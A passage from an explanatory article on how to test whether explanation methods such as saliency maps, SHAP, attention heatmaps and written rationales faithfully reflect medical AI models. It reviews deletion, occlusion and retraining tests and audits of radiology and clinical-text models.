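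Here is one step of such a curve, with invented numbers. The pneumonia model gives an X-ray a 0.90 probability of pneumonia, and the map highlights a tenth of the image. The tester hides that tenth, then separately hides a random tenth for comparison. The tester does both with two kinds of fill.

| Hidden area | Natural-looking fill | Black fill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Highlighted tenth | 0.35 | 0.35 |
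| Random tenth | 0.82 | 0.40 |

With the natural-looking fill, hiding the highlighted tenth lowers the score by 0.55 and hiding the random tenth lowers it by 0.08, so the highlighted region matters to the model. With the black fill, hiding the random tenth lowers the score by 0.50, so most of the 0.55 drop now comes from the artificial patch and only 0.05 can be attributed to the highlighted region. Hiding only the highlighted tenth would show the same fall from 0.90 to 0.35 with either fill, so it couldn't distinguish the two cases.

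Like LIME, a removal test can create an OOD input. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region revealed on a plain background, which a classifier may call a balloon, so they used a blurred background for insertion. They kept a constant fill for deletion because a good classifier can often guess what is under a small blurred area from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion often starts from a black one.

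Any fill used to replace part of an image adds information of its own. Even a perfectly realistic patch of healthy lung is evidence against pneumonia, so the model's output for pneumonia may fall because of the patch the tester added.

### Seven methods and four ways to hide a patch

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the fill used for hidden regions matters in deletion tests on breast MRI. Their transformer classifies a scan of one breast as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They evaluated seven explanation methods on 116 test samples, hiding another 5% of the image at each step.

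Three of their fills replace a patch with a fixed intensity: a black darker than anything in the test scans, a white brighter than anything in them, or the lowest intensity in the scan being tested. The fourth approach, attention masking, leaves the patch out of the transformer's attention computation, so it needs no replacement. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for three of the methods and for a random ranking of patches.

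| Ranking of patches | Black | Scan's minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black fill, Grad-CAM barely beat the random ranking and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. Both did clearly better than random with attention masking. Grad-CAM's score was nearly the same in both columns, but the random score changed because black patches distort the output wherever they are placed, as in the invented example.

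Attention masking seems better here, but it works only on transformers and requires access to the model's internals. A model trained on whole images might also respond unusually to missing patches.

A deletion test follows the model's output for one class, so a Grad-CAM map made for that class has an unfair advantage over an attention map, which isn't specific to any class. Poolpol and colleagues removed this advantage by averaging each gradient-based map over the three classes. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than plain attention rollout's 0.413. Gradient attention rollout, which weights the attention by class gradients, worsened from 0.336 to 0.409. Part of these methods' lead therefore seems to come from using class information. The averaged versions also used absolute gradients, whereas the originals discarded negative ones, so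 this difference may explain some of the change in scores.

These results all come from one model with an accuracy of 0.57. Poolpol and colleagues argue that an explanation should reflect the model however accurate the model is. That is right as a definition of faithfulness, but a more accurate model may use the scan differently, and they accept that their ranking of explanation methods may not hold for such a model.

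### Removing and retraining

If filled-in patches disrupt a model's predictions because its training images had none, one solution is to train on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) call their version of this test ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing random pixels, the pixels ranked highest in the map were informative.

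Retraining makes a large difference. On ImageNet, the network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on whole images to 0.5% after the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels therefore held enough information to recognise most objects, and most of the original drop occurred because the altered images were unlike those the first network was trained on.

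Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 variables, only 4 of them informative, and ranked the variables in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until the test began removing the informative variables.

On photographs, input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Averaging the squared maps from 15 noisy copies of the image did far better, as did taking the variance across the 15 maps. Simply averaging the 15 maps did worse than using a single map.

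However, ROAR tests whether pixels hold information that *some* network could use, while a hospital would want to know whether a map is faithful to the network already in use. For example, a map might correctly highlight the metal token that the model relies on. Once the tester removes the tokens from every X-ray, a retrained network can recognise the hospital from other parts of the image, and its accuracy may hardly change. ROAR would then score a faithful map badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant information and suggest testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply when the last copy of the information is removed.

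*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent blurriness bias in both ROAR and ROAD, a related test meant to keep altered images closer to the training data. So a map's score can depend on how blurred it is as well as on whether it reflects the model.

### Hiding one patch at a time

Patch occlusion measures the influence of each region separately. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, use it on models that answer questions about chest X-rays. They divide the image into a 16 by 16 grid, fill one patch with grey, and record how much the margin *m* in favour of the model's answer falls:

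*δ* = *m*(original) − *m*(patch hidden)

Repeating this for all 256 patches produces a second map, measured directly from the output. The rank correlation between this map and the heatmap is then computed. A strong positive correlation means the heatmap gives its highest scores to the patches the answer depends on most. A correlation near zero means the heatmap's ranking of the patches is uninformative.

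Hiding a patch can also raise the margin, so the tester has to decide whether such a patch counts as important. For one model, the correlation with its attention map was −0.10 using signed values of *δ* and −0.26 using absolute values.

The fill matters here as well. To check its effect, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran a related test on another model, comparing the effect of hiding the region a radiologist had marked with that of hiding a random region of the same size. On one dataset the difference was 0.568 with grey fill and 0.692 with blur, so the grey fill did not cause the difference.

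A more basic weakness is that hiding one patch at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. A model might give a probability of 0.90 if it detects an opacity in either lung and 0.10 if it detects none. If both lungs have an opacity, hiding either one leaves the output at 0.90, so the occlusion map is blank in both places even though the output depends entirely on them. The hospital signature in the pneumonia data would be just as hard to find this way, since most individual regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital.

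### Deleting words

Two measures apply the same idea to text. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the software deletes the words an explanation cites. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the software keeps only those words.

Suppose a model reads a patient's notes, estimates the risk of sepsis at 0.80, and cites a sentence about raised lactate. Deleting that sentence lowers the estimate to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.50 (higher is better). Keeping only that sentence gives an estimate of 0.75, so sufficiency is 0.05 (lower is better). If the notes mentioned the lactate level twice, deleting one mention might leave the estimate at 0.78. Comprehensiveness would then be poor even though the model did use lactate, while sufficiency would still be good. An explanation that cited the entire record would score well on both measures, so a fair test also deletes and keeps the same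 amount of randomly chosen text for comparison.

In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) tested the faithfulness of explanations for predictions about clinical trials, such as whether a trial would run to completion. Shen divided the change in the prediction after deleting the cited passages by the change after deleting the same number of random passages. A ratio of 1 means that the citations were no better than random. Shen also counted how often the prediction moved in the expected direction. In the deletion tests, explanations taken from a simple additive model were more faithful than the rationales that language models wrote for their own answers.

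Deleting words can also change what a text means. Removing "no" from "no fever" reverses the finding. The remaining fragments are also unfamiliar to a model trained on complete notes, just as an X-ray with parts removed is unfamiliar to an image classifier.

### Planting a shortcut

The tests so far try to work out what the model used, but a developer can also train a model to use a known feature. The developer adds a marker, such as a small letter in the corner, to most of the training images with one diagnosis and trains the model. The developer then confirms that erasing the marker changes the output and checks whether the explanation highlights the marker. If it doesn't, the explanation method has failed on a case where the right answer is known.

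A passing result needs a control, because an edge detector would also highlight a small, sharp letter, whether or not the model used it. The developer should train a second model on images without the marker and check that its maps do not highlight the marker.

Yona and Greenfeld ran a similar test. They added shapes to pictures of handwritten digits, then trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit, each with 99% accuracy. For the same picture, input gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. They got similar results with pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one of the two determined the label. Their evidence consists mainly of example maps judged by eye. A planted marker is also easy to detect, and a method that finds one may still miss a shortcut such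 as image sharpness.

### What some attributions can never guarantee

Passing a test on some models doesn't guarantee that a method will work on the next one. For an important family of methods, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that no such guarantee exists. Their theorem has three premises:

- The method is complete (its attributions sum to the output's difference from the comparison average) and linear. Linear means that if the model just adds up separate functions of each variable, each variable gets the attribution it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.
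- The model could be any of a rich set of functions, including ones made of straight segments. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.
- The comparison cases include values outside the small range around the patient's own value that the user is asking about.

The user wants to know how the model behaves within that range, for example whether the estimated risk rises or falls with a blood test. The theorem says that any rule for answering from the attribution alone satisfies

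specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both are worst cases over all the models that might be in use. Tossing a coin achieves equality. A rule guaranteed to recognise 90% of the models in which the risk falls can therefore be guaranteed to get at most 10% of the others right.

An example with one variable shows why. Suppose the variable is a blood test result, with a comparison value of 0 and a patient's value of 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 at the comparison value to 0.5 at the patient's value, and keeps rising. Model B's output climbs from 0 to 1 at the halfway point, then falls, passing through 0.5 at the patient's value. Completeness requires the same attribution for both models, 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. But a slightly higher test result would raise the predicted risk in model A and lower it in model B. Linearity extends the example to models with many variables. In a similar example,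 a variable that strongly affects the output gets an attribution of zero.

This is a statement about worst cases, so it doesn't mean that every SHAP value misleads. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tables of data and three image collections. They tested whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to a feature, and which direction of change in the feature would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Input gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of the gradient did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image experiments only tested single pixels, though, whereas a radiologist would want to know about a region.

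Despite the theorem, attributions describe a linear model correctly, and the plain gradient shows how sufficiently small input changes affect the output. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM or attention rollout, because their values need not add up to the output, but that is not evidence that they are faithful.

The most useful exception is to put the question to the model directly. To learn whether a pixel matters, the software can try random values for it and see whether the output moves. If the output can change by at most *L* times the change in the input, *n* random trials within a distance *δ* will detect an effect of size *ε* with a probability of at least

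1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, five trials give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that change together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 evaluations. A narrower question needs far fewer. To find out whether the metal token matters on one X-ray, a developer can cover it with nearby pixels and run the model once more.

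### Tests that can run on one patient

Developers can evaluate an explanation method before release using tests that scramble or retrain the model. Tests that only alter the input can check the explanation for a single patient while the model is in use.

| Test | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weight randomisation | Before release | A new map for each image and each scrambled stage |
| Label randomisation | Before release | A full training run on shuffled labels |
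| ROAR | Before release | 25 training runs for one method at five levels of removal, with five repeats |
| Planted shortcut | Before release | Two training runs, one with the marker and one without |
| Hiding one region | During use | 21 evaluations with 19 random regions for comparison |
| Deletion curve in 5% steps | During use | 21 evaluations, and about 20 more for each random ranking |
| Patch occlusion, 16 by 16 | During use | 257 evaluations, including the original |
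| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | During use | 3 evaluations, and 2 more for each random selection of text |

Using 19 random regions makes it possible to test the map on a single patient, because if the map is no better than random, its region has only a 1 in 20 chance of causing the largest drop. The random regions must have the same size, shape and fill as the highlighted one, since a solid block and scattered dots disturb a model differently.

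If one evaluation takes 0.1 seconds, hiding one region takes about 2 seconds, patch occlusion takes 26 seconds, and the 20,000 evaluations for ten pixels take 33 minutes. Patch occlusion would take about 13 minutes for a large language model that needs 3 seconds per answer, although software can process many altered copies at once. Except for attention masking, the tests that run during use work without access to the model's weights, but the product must accept altered images and return a probability. If a product returned only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", with a threshold of 0.5, its output would not change when the probability fell from 0.90 to 0.55.

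## Do explanations of medical AI pass the tests?

The early audits in radiology found problems with every heatmap method they examined. But much of their testing measured localisation, or how well a heatmap marks the diseased region, and a heatmap that misses that region may still describe the model accurately.

### Three audits of radiology heatmaps

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020 preprint, published in a radiology journal in 2021) tested eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and one for pneumonia. To measure localisation, the researchers treated each pixel as a separate case and calculated how well the heat map picked out pixels inside the region that experts had marked. Their score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for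 a perfect map.

As a baseline, an "average mask" was averaged from all the marked regions in the training and validation data. This mask is the same for every patient, and it scored 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia. Only one of the eight methods, XRAI, beat it, with 0.224 and 0.519. XRAI builds on integrated gradients but highlights whole regions instead of single pixels. Networks trained specifically to find the abnormal regions scored 0.404 and 0.596.

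Arun and colleagues also scrambled the model's weights. A method passed if the scrambled network's maps resembled the original maps less than two different patients' maps resembled each other. They also compared the maps from two separately trained copies of one network, and the maps from two networks with different designs. They measured similarity with an index that is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no shared structure.

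| Test | Property | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the average mask | Localisation | Neither dataset | Both |
| Map changes when the weights are random | Faithfulness | Both | Neither dataset |
| Similarity above 0.5 between two copies of a network | Stability | Pneumonia only | Both |
| Similarity above 0.5 between two network designs | Stability | Pneumonia only | Pneumonia only |

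The method that located disease best was also one of only two that failed the scrambling test on both datasets, so a developer who chose a method by localisation would have picked one whose maps depend little on what the model has learned. The stability rows are harder to interpret, because two networks may reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, and faithful maps would then differ. Guided backpropagation failed the scrambling test on everyday photographs but passed it on both sets of X-rays, so a result from one kind of image may not hold for another.

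Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured only localisation. They compared maps from seven saliency methods with outlines drawn by radiologists, and had other radiologists outline the same X-rays as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small abnormalities and those with complex shapes. A low score may be caused by the model rather than the saliency map.

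Improving localisation doesn't necessarily improve faithfulness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, examined a training method meant to improve the heatmaps of a model that classifies brain tumours on MRI. With the method, the heatmaps matched the marked tumours more closely and the insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78. However, the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third removal test gave 0.57 with and without the method.

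In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues came closer to testing faithfulness. They checked whether a saliency map changes when the model's output changes and stays the same when the output stays the same. They measured the correlation between the two changes and counted values above 0.5 as high.

In one experiment, researchers altered chest X-rays very slightly to flip the model's answer without changing the heat map. The AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.01, meaning that the model now ranked healthy patients above sick ones almost every time, yet the average similarity between old and new maps was at least 0.76. For one patient, the estimated probability of atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) dropped from 67.1% to 2% with little change in the map. The correlation was at most about 0.25 for any of the seven methods. In another experiment,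 the researchers kept the output fixed and shifted the heat towards a square in the top right corner. The AUROC stayed at 0.88 and the heat moved to the corner, with correlations of at most 0.12.

They also tested a commercial vendor's prototype without access to its internals, using images altered to fool three of their own networks. The prototype's average AUROC fell by 8.6%, while the similarity of its maps stayed above 0.88.

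The corner experiment is the more damaging of the two. A heatmap shows where the evidence is, and the same area can lead a model to opposite diagnoses, so a map that stays the same when the diagnosis changes isn't always wrong. A map that moves to an irrelevant corner while the diagnosis stays the same is much harder to defend. However, both experiments relied on deliberate manipulation, so they show that the map or the diagnosis can change without the other, but not how often this happens on ordinary scans.

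Zhang and colleagues also showed two radiologists 270 pairs of original and altered X-rays and asked them to pick out the altered one. The radiologists were right for 23.3% and 44.8% of pairs, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the alterations are hard to see. That is reasonable for the 44.8% result, which is close to guessing. But guessing would give about 135 correct answers, and the other radiologist gave only 63. If that radiologist had to choose an image from every pair, such a low score suggests that they could see a difference but often mistook the original for the altered image.

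### Language models that read X-rays

A vision-language model takes an X-ray and a written question, such as whether the heart is enlarged, and answers in words. Developers often present its attention weights as a heatmap of the evidence for its answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan, whose occlusion procedure the previous section described, tested such heatmaps in three ways.

The researchers studied the original MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, and two versions they had fine-tuned to give consistent answers when a question is rephrased. They also studied LLaVA-RAD, which specialises in radiology, CheXagent, which specialises in chest X-rays, and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model. Two conventional X-ray classifiers served as controls.

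The first test compared attention with boxes that radiologists had drawn on 637 X-rays from PadChest, a public collection. For the original MedGemma, attention covered the radiologists' box less (0.037) than a shifted box (0.042), a box of random size (0.048) or a box placed far away (0.052). The 95% confidence interval for the radiologists' box runs from 0.031 to 0.044, so the difference from the shifted box may be due to chance. Still, a useful heatmap should have covered the radiologists' box far more than the others.

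The second test covered 643 cases and used the more precise outlines that Saporta and colleagues had collected. No method put more than 22% of a language model's heat inside the outline. Fine-tuning improved one result. The hottest point of MedGemma's attention map fell inside the outline in 7.2% of cases with the original model and in 42.9% after all layers were fine-tuned.

These two tests concern localisation, while the third, patch occlusion, concerns faithfulness. For PadChest, the table shows how well attention matched the effects of occlusion and how much of each lay inside the radiologist's box.

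| Model | Rank correlation of attention with occlusion effect | Occlusion effect inside the box | Attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

The two right-hand columns show that a heatmap can mislead in either direction. MedGemma relied on the marked region more than its attention suggested, so a radiologist who judged it by the heatmap would underrate the model. Qwen3-VL had the most attention inside the marked region, but hiding that region had little effect compared with hiding the rest of the image, so its heatmap would falsely reassure a radiologist.

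The negative correlations are small, and on another collection, VinDr-CXR, the three MedGemma versions had slightly positive ones, between 0.05 and 0.06. Attention therefore carries almost no information about which patches matter, but these results don't show that it points away from the evidence. Other explanation methods did no better on PadChest. Attention rollout, integrated gradients and attention multiplied by gradients all correlated negatively with the size of the occlusion effects. RISE, which hides many random parts of the image at once, had a correlation of about 0.01 because the models barely responded to the hidden parts.

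LLaVA-RAD is the only model in the table with a positive correlation, but it hardly uses the image. In earlier work that Sadanandan and Behzadan cite, it gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases. Its attention map correlates weakly with occlusion effects that are close to zero. A correlation between a heatmap and occlusion effects is therefore meaningful only if the model uses the image. Fine-tuning for consistent answers can make a model ignore the image more. The fully fine-tuned MedGemma changed its answer less often when the question was rephrased, but gave the same answer without the image in up to 77.9% of cases.

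CheXagent doesn't expose its attention, so Sadanandan and Behzadan tested the model's decisions instead of a heatmap, using the comparison of marked and random regions from the previous section. The difference was 0.568 on VinDr-CXR but only 0.038 on PadChest, where the confidence interval includes zero. A vendor could truthfully report from the VinDr-CXR result that the model relies on the right part of the X-ray, but a hospital whose images resembled PadChest might not see that behaviour.

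### Do ordinary classifiers pass?

The audit gives occlusion correlations only for the language models, so its results don't show that the Grad-CAM maps of the two conventional classifiers match how their outputs change when parts of the image are hidden. This leaves the audit's conclusion that the classifiers pass the tests that the language models fail unsupported for occlusion.

The localisation results favour the classifiers, but the difference is one of degree. Both classifiers beat shuffled heatmaps on every measure, with p-values below 0.0001. But for one of them, Grad-CAM put only 20.9% of its heat inside the outlines, about the same as the 21.4% for the fully fine-tuned MedGemma. The best language-model configuration also beat shuffled heatmaps on at least one measure for eight of the ten findings.

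One classifier scored 0.690 on the insertion test, which does bear on faithfulness, when pixels were ranked by its heatmap, and 0.666 when they were ranked at random. Sadanandan and Behzadan call this a real effect, and it is statistically reliable. However, the 0.024 difference is no larger than the upper limit they give for the language models' effects, which they dismiss as uniformly small. The audit gives good reason to distrust the language models' heatmaps, but its evidence in favor of the classifiers' heatmaps is much weaker.

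### Heatmaps for image transformers

Transformer image classifiers raise a separate problem, because Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) compared Grad-CAM with an attention-based method on a transformer that detects pneumothorax. Across three X-ray datasets, the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, was 0.09 to 0.12 for Grad-CAM and 0.02 to 0.04 for the attention-based method. The attention-based method also did better when the test removed the *least* important areas first, which should keep the model's output high for as long as possible.

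*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) later found an even larger difference on industrial images. Grad-CAM on a small transformer had a deletion score of 0.492 (lower is better), slightly worse than the 0.480 of a random ranking. Attention rollout on the same model scored 0.221. This was about 0.30 better than Grad-CAM on a convolutional network, and roughly half of that difference came from combining the attention of all twelve layers instead of using one.

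Which explanation method is more faithful seems to depend on the model. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM beat plain rollout, at least when Grad-CAM could use information about the predicted class, so rollout shouldn't be recommended for every medical transformer. A vendor who replaces a convolutional network with a transformer should test the heatmaps again, even if they look the same on screen.

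### Five images per class

Some medical papers now report deletion and insertion scores, which is better than showing a few attractive heatmaps, but the scores can still be very weak evidence. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* (Abinash and Krishnamoorthy, 2026) used 20 images, five per class, to test explanations of a model that sorts retinal photographs into four classes.

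| Class | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion divided by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | 0.640 | 0.618 | 0.97 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.518 | 0.578 | 1.17 |
| Glaucoma | 0.331 | 0.446 | 1.66 |
| Normal | 0.507 | 0.547 | 1.09 |

The study gives no scores for a random ranking, but we can estimate their ratio. If the tester fills hidden areas the same way in both tests, deleting a random 30% of the picture leaves a random 70% visible, just as inserting a random 70% does. The deletion and insertion curves are then mirror images on average, so the areas under them are equal and their ratio is about 1. On that basis, the ratio of 0.97 for cataract is no better than chance.

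The cataract score is also strange because the highest probability this model gave to any class on its internal test images was 0.716. If the deletion curve plots plain probabilities, an average of 0.640 means that the model's probability for cataract stayed close to that maximum while the picture was being removed. Cataract makes a photograph of the retina look dull and blurred, and removing detail may do the same, so the test may create signs of the disease while removing the original evidence for it.

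The glaucoma result looks much better, and it agrees with heatmaps that highlight the optic nerve, which glaucoma damages. But the deletion score has a spread of ±0.176. If that is the standard deviation across five images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.55, which includes the scores for diabetic retinopathy and normal eyes. Abinash and Krishnamoorthy advise caution because the sample is small, but they still describe the analysis as quantitative evidence of faithfulness. That description is too strong, particularly for cataract.

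Evaluations involving people are also uncommon. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of explainable AI in medical imaging, found them in only 10 studies (8%). In studies of lung nodules, Grad-CAM maps overlapped with radiologists' markings by 41%, while maps from a variant, Grad-CAM++, overlapped by 73%. The difference in plausibility is large, but it doesn't show which method's maps are more faithful.

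### Explanations of patient records

A patient record has no region that a radiologist could outline, so an auditor has to check whether explanations are stable, whether methods agree, and what happens when a value changes.

Stability is a particular concern for LIME because it relies on random draws. Suppose that with unlimited draws it would give a patient's lactate a weight of 0.12 and the patient's age a weight of 0.10, and that a single run adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each. About one run in four would then rank age above lactate, and two runs would disagree about the order 36% of the time. Four times as many draws would halve the error and reduce disagreement to about 14%. If a vendor makes the software reuse the same random draws, every run gives the same answer and the product looks stable, but the ranking is no more accurate.

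Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret. For example, a model might estimate a risk of 0.80 if either or both of two blood tests are abnormal and 0.20 if both are normal. For a patient with two abnormal results, SHAP attributes 0.30 to each test when the comparison patient has normal results. A removal test, which resets one result to normal, attributes nothing to either, because the other result keeps the risk at 0.80. Both calculations are correct, but SHAP divides up the difference from the comparison patient, while the removal test shows how the estimate would change if one result were normal. A doctor who read the SHAP value as a forecast would wrongly expect the estimate to fall to 0.50 if one abnormality were corrected.

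An audit should therefore start by identifying the question the doctor wants to answer, then answer it by testing the model directly. This matters most for questions about direction, such as whether a higher blood pressure would raise the predicted risk. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP performed close to random guessing on such questions.

### Written reasons

Many language models now explain their predictions in sentences. Shen's deletion tests, described earlier, measured whether these explanations cite the text that matters to the prediction. The models read clinical trial plans, not patient records, and had to quote up to five pieces of evidence for each prediction. Shen compared them with a simple additive model, which detects named concepts in the plan, such as a requirement to confirm cancer under a microscope, and adds up a weight for each.

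| Trial completion, 250 plans | Effect of deleting the cited text, relative to random text |
|---|---|
| Additive model | 2.6 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 1.2 |

Both language models scored close to 1, the value for random passages, so their reasons were only slightly informative. For 37% of the plans, deepseek-v4-flash gave exactly the same probability after the evidence it had cited was removed. Across the two tasks Shen examined, 16% to 19% of the language models' quotations could not be found in the plan. A hospital could check quotations automatically with a text search before showing an explanation to anyone.

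The additive model also shows that a correct explanation can get a mediocre score on the deletion test. Its prediction is the sum of the contributions it lists, so those contributions are correct by construction. Yet deleting the passages it cited moved the prediction in the expected direction for only 79% of the plans, compared with 68–74% for the language models across both tasks. One possible reason is that a concept may appear elsewhere in the text, so deleting a single passage doesn't remove it. On the other task, predicting how many people a trial would enrol, all three models had ratios between 1.8 and 1.9. The additive model may have had a small advantage on trial completion because it reads only the first part of each text, and some of the random passages may have come from the rest.

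Shen's other experiments show that written evidence can change a model's answer if the model receives it before answering. When deepseek-v4-flash read a list of the detected concepts and how strongly each had predicted the outcome of past trials, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) rose from 61.0% to 71.2%. Shen then reversed the direction of every item, so that signs of early termination appeared as signs of completion. The model followed this wrong evidence too, and its balanced accuracy fell to 18.2 points below its score without the list.

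The same idea could test the reasons a model gives, provided it writes them before its answer. The tester would change "lactate is raised" to "lactate is normal" and let the model continue. If the estimated risk of sepsis stays the same, the sentence about lactate probably did not affect it. For a model that reads X-rays, a simpler test is to take the image away. If LLaVA-RAD gives the same answer without the X-ray, a shadow on the lung can't be the reason for that answer, even if the model described the shadow accurately.

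## Can an explanation show that a prediction is wrong?

People who want to use explanations as a safeguard claim that they can expose a flaw in the model, reveal that the patients or equipment have changed, or show that the output for one patient is wrong. Readers can easily mistake evidence for one of these claims as support for the others. A radiologist deciding whether to act on the model's output for an X-ray needs the third claim to be true, but it has the least support.

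### Finding a shortcut nobody suspected

The case for using saliency maps to find flawed models rests largely on success stories. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recall one in which LIME showed that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. The best-known medical case is DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's work on COVID-19 X-rays, where, according to its title, the models select shortcuts over signal. Pathak and colleagues describe work in which explanation methods traced COVID-19 predictions to areas outside the lungs, and masking those areas improved detection.

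Spectral relevance analysis, which Pathak and colleagues also describe, sorts the heatmaps of many images into clusters, so that a developer can look at a few recurring patterns instead of thousands of individual heatmaps. If one cluster of pneumonia heatmaps always highlights the same corner of the film, the developer can check that corner for a metal token. The method needs a lot of data and computation.

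Success stories don't show how often people looked at the maps and missed the problem. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-ray. To test whether explanations would warn her, they built models with known faults by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then added the same signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes, and counted how often its answer switched. They classed a model as faulty if more than 85% of its answers switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal.

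On hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, attribution maps could reveal a visible signal when the tester already knew what it was, but they did less well when the signal was a blur. When the images didn't contain the signal, testers couldn't use the maps to tell a faulty model from a normal one conclusively. The maps could also highlight a tag that the model ignored. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to cover the tag and run the model again, but not proof of a shortcut.

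Testing on images without the signal is harsh, since no map can highlight a tag that isn't there, and a hospital whose films carry the tag would have a chance to notice it. But Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and the researchers warned only one group about possible shortcuts. None of the three kinds of explanation helped the unwarned group detect the faulty models, and saliency maps didn't help the warned group either. Only a method that scores the influence of named concepts helped the warned group, and only when the signal was visible. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better, since they know what a side marker looks like.

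*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation detect them.

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) ask whether a model whose maps match the experts' markings also works better on new data. They first made artificial images in which the model had to tell whether there were one or two crosses. In the training images, the position of a small box in one of the bottom corners gave away the answer, and in the test images the corners were swapped. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and scored an AUROC of 0, the worst possible. Training methods that discouraged the network from using anything outside the crosses improved its performance and moved the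 heat in its maps away from the box.

One exception was a network trained on images with everything outside the crosses scrambled, so it could not learn what the box meant. It worked well on the test images, but its maps still highlighted the box, so a developer who judged it by its maps would have rejected a sound model.

Viviano and colleagues created training sets of real medical images in which the disease was correlated with the hospital or with the angle of the X-ray. Several training methods improved performance when this correlation changed, but how well a network performed was not strongly related to how closely its maps matched the experts' markings. They suggest that the cause of poor performance may not always have a location in the image, as with the hospital signature in the pneumonia data.

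Agreement with experts measures plausibility, so this result doesn't show that faithful maps are useless. It also doesn't overturn the findings on COVID-19, because researchers can spot a possible shortcut in a map and then confirm it by experiment. But it would be a mistake to conclude that a model is sound because its maps look unremarkable.

### Noticing that the setting has changed

Explanations may also help a hospital notice that its patients have changed. *Explanation Shift* (2023) proposes comparing the SHAP values of new cases with those of the training data. A case's SHAP values add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction, so two cases with different predictions must differ in at least one SHAP value. If the distribution of predictions changes, the distribution of explanations must therefore change too. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data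 via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the same result and notes that the distribution of explanations can also change when the distribution of predictions doesn't.

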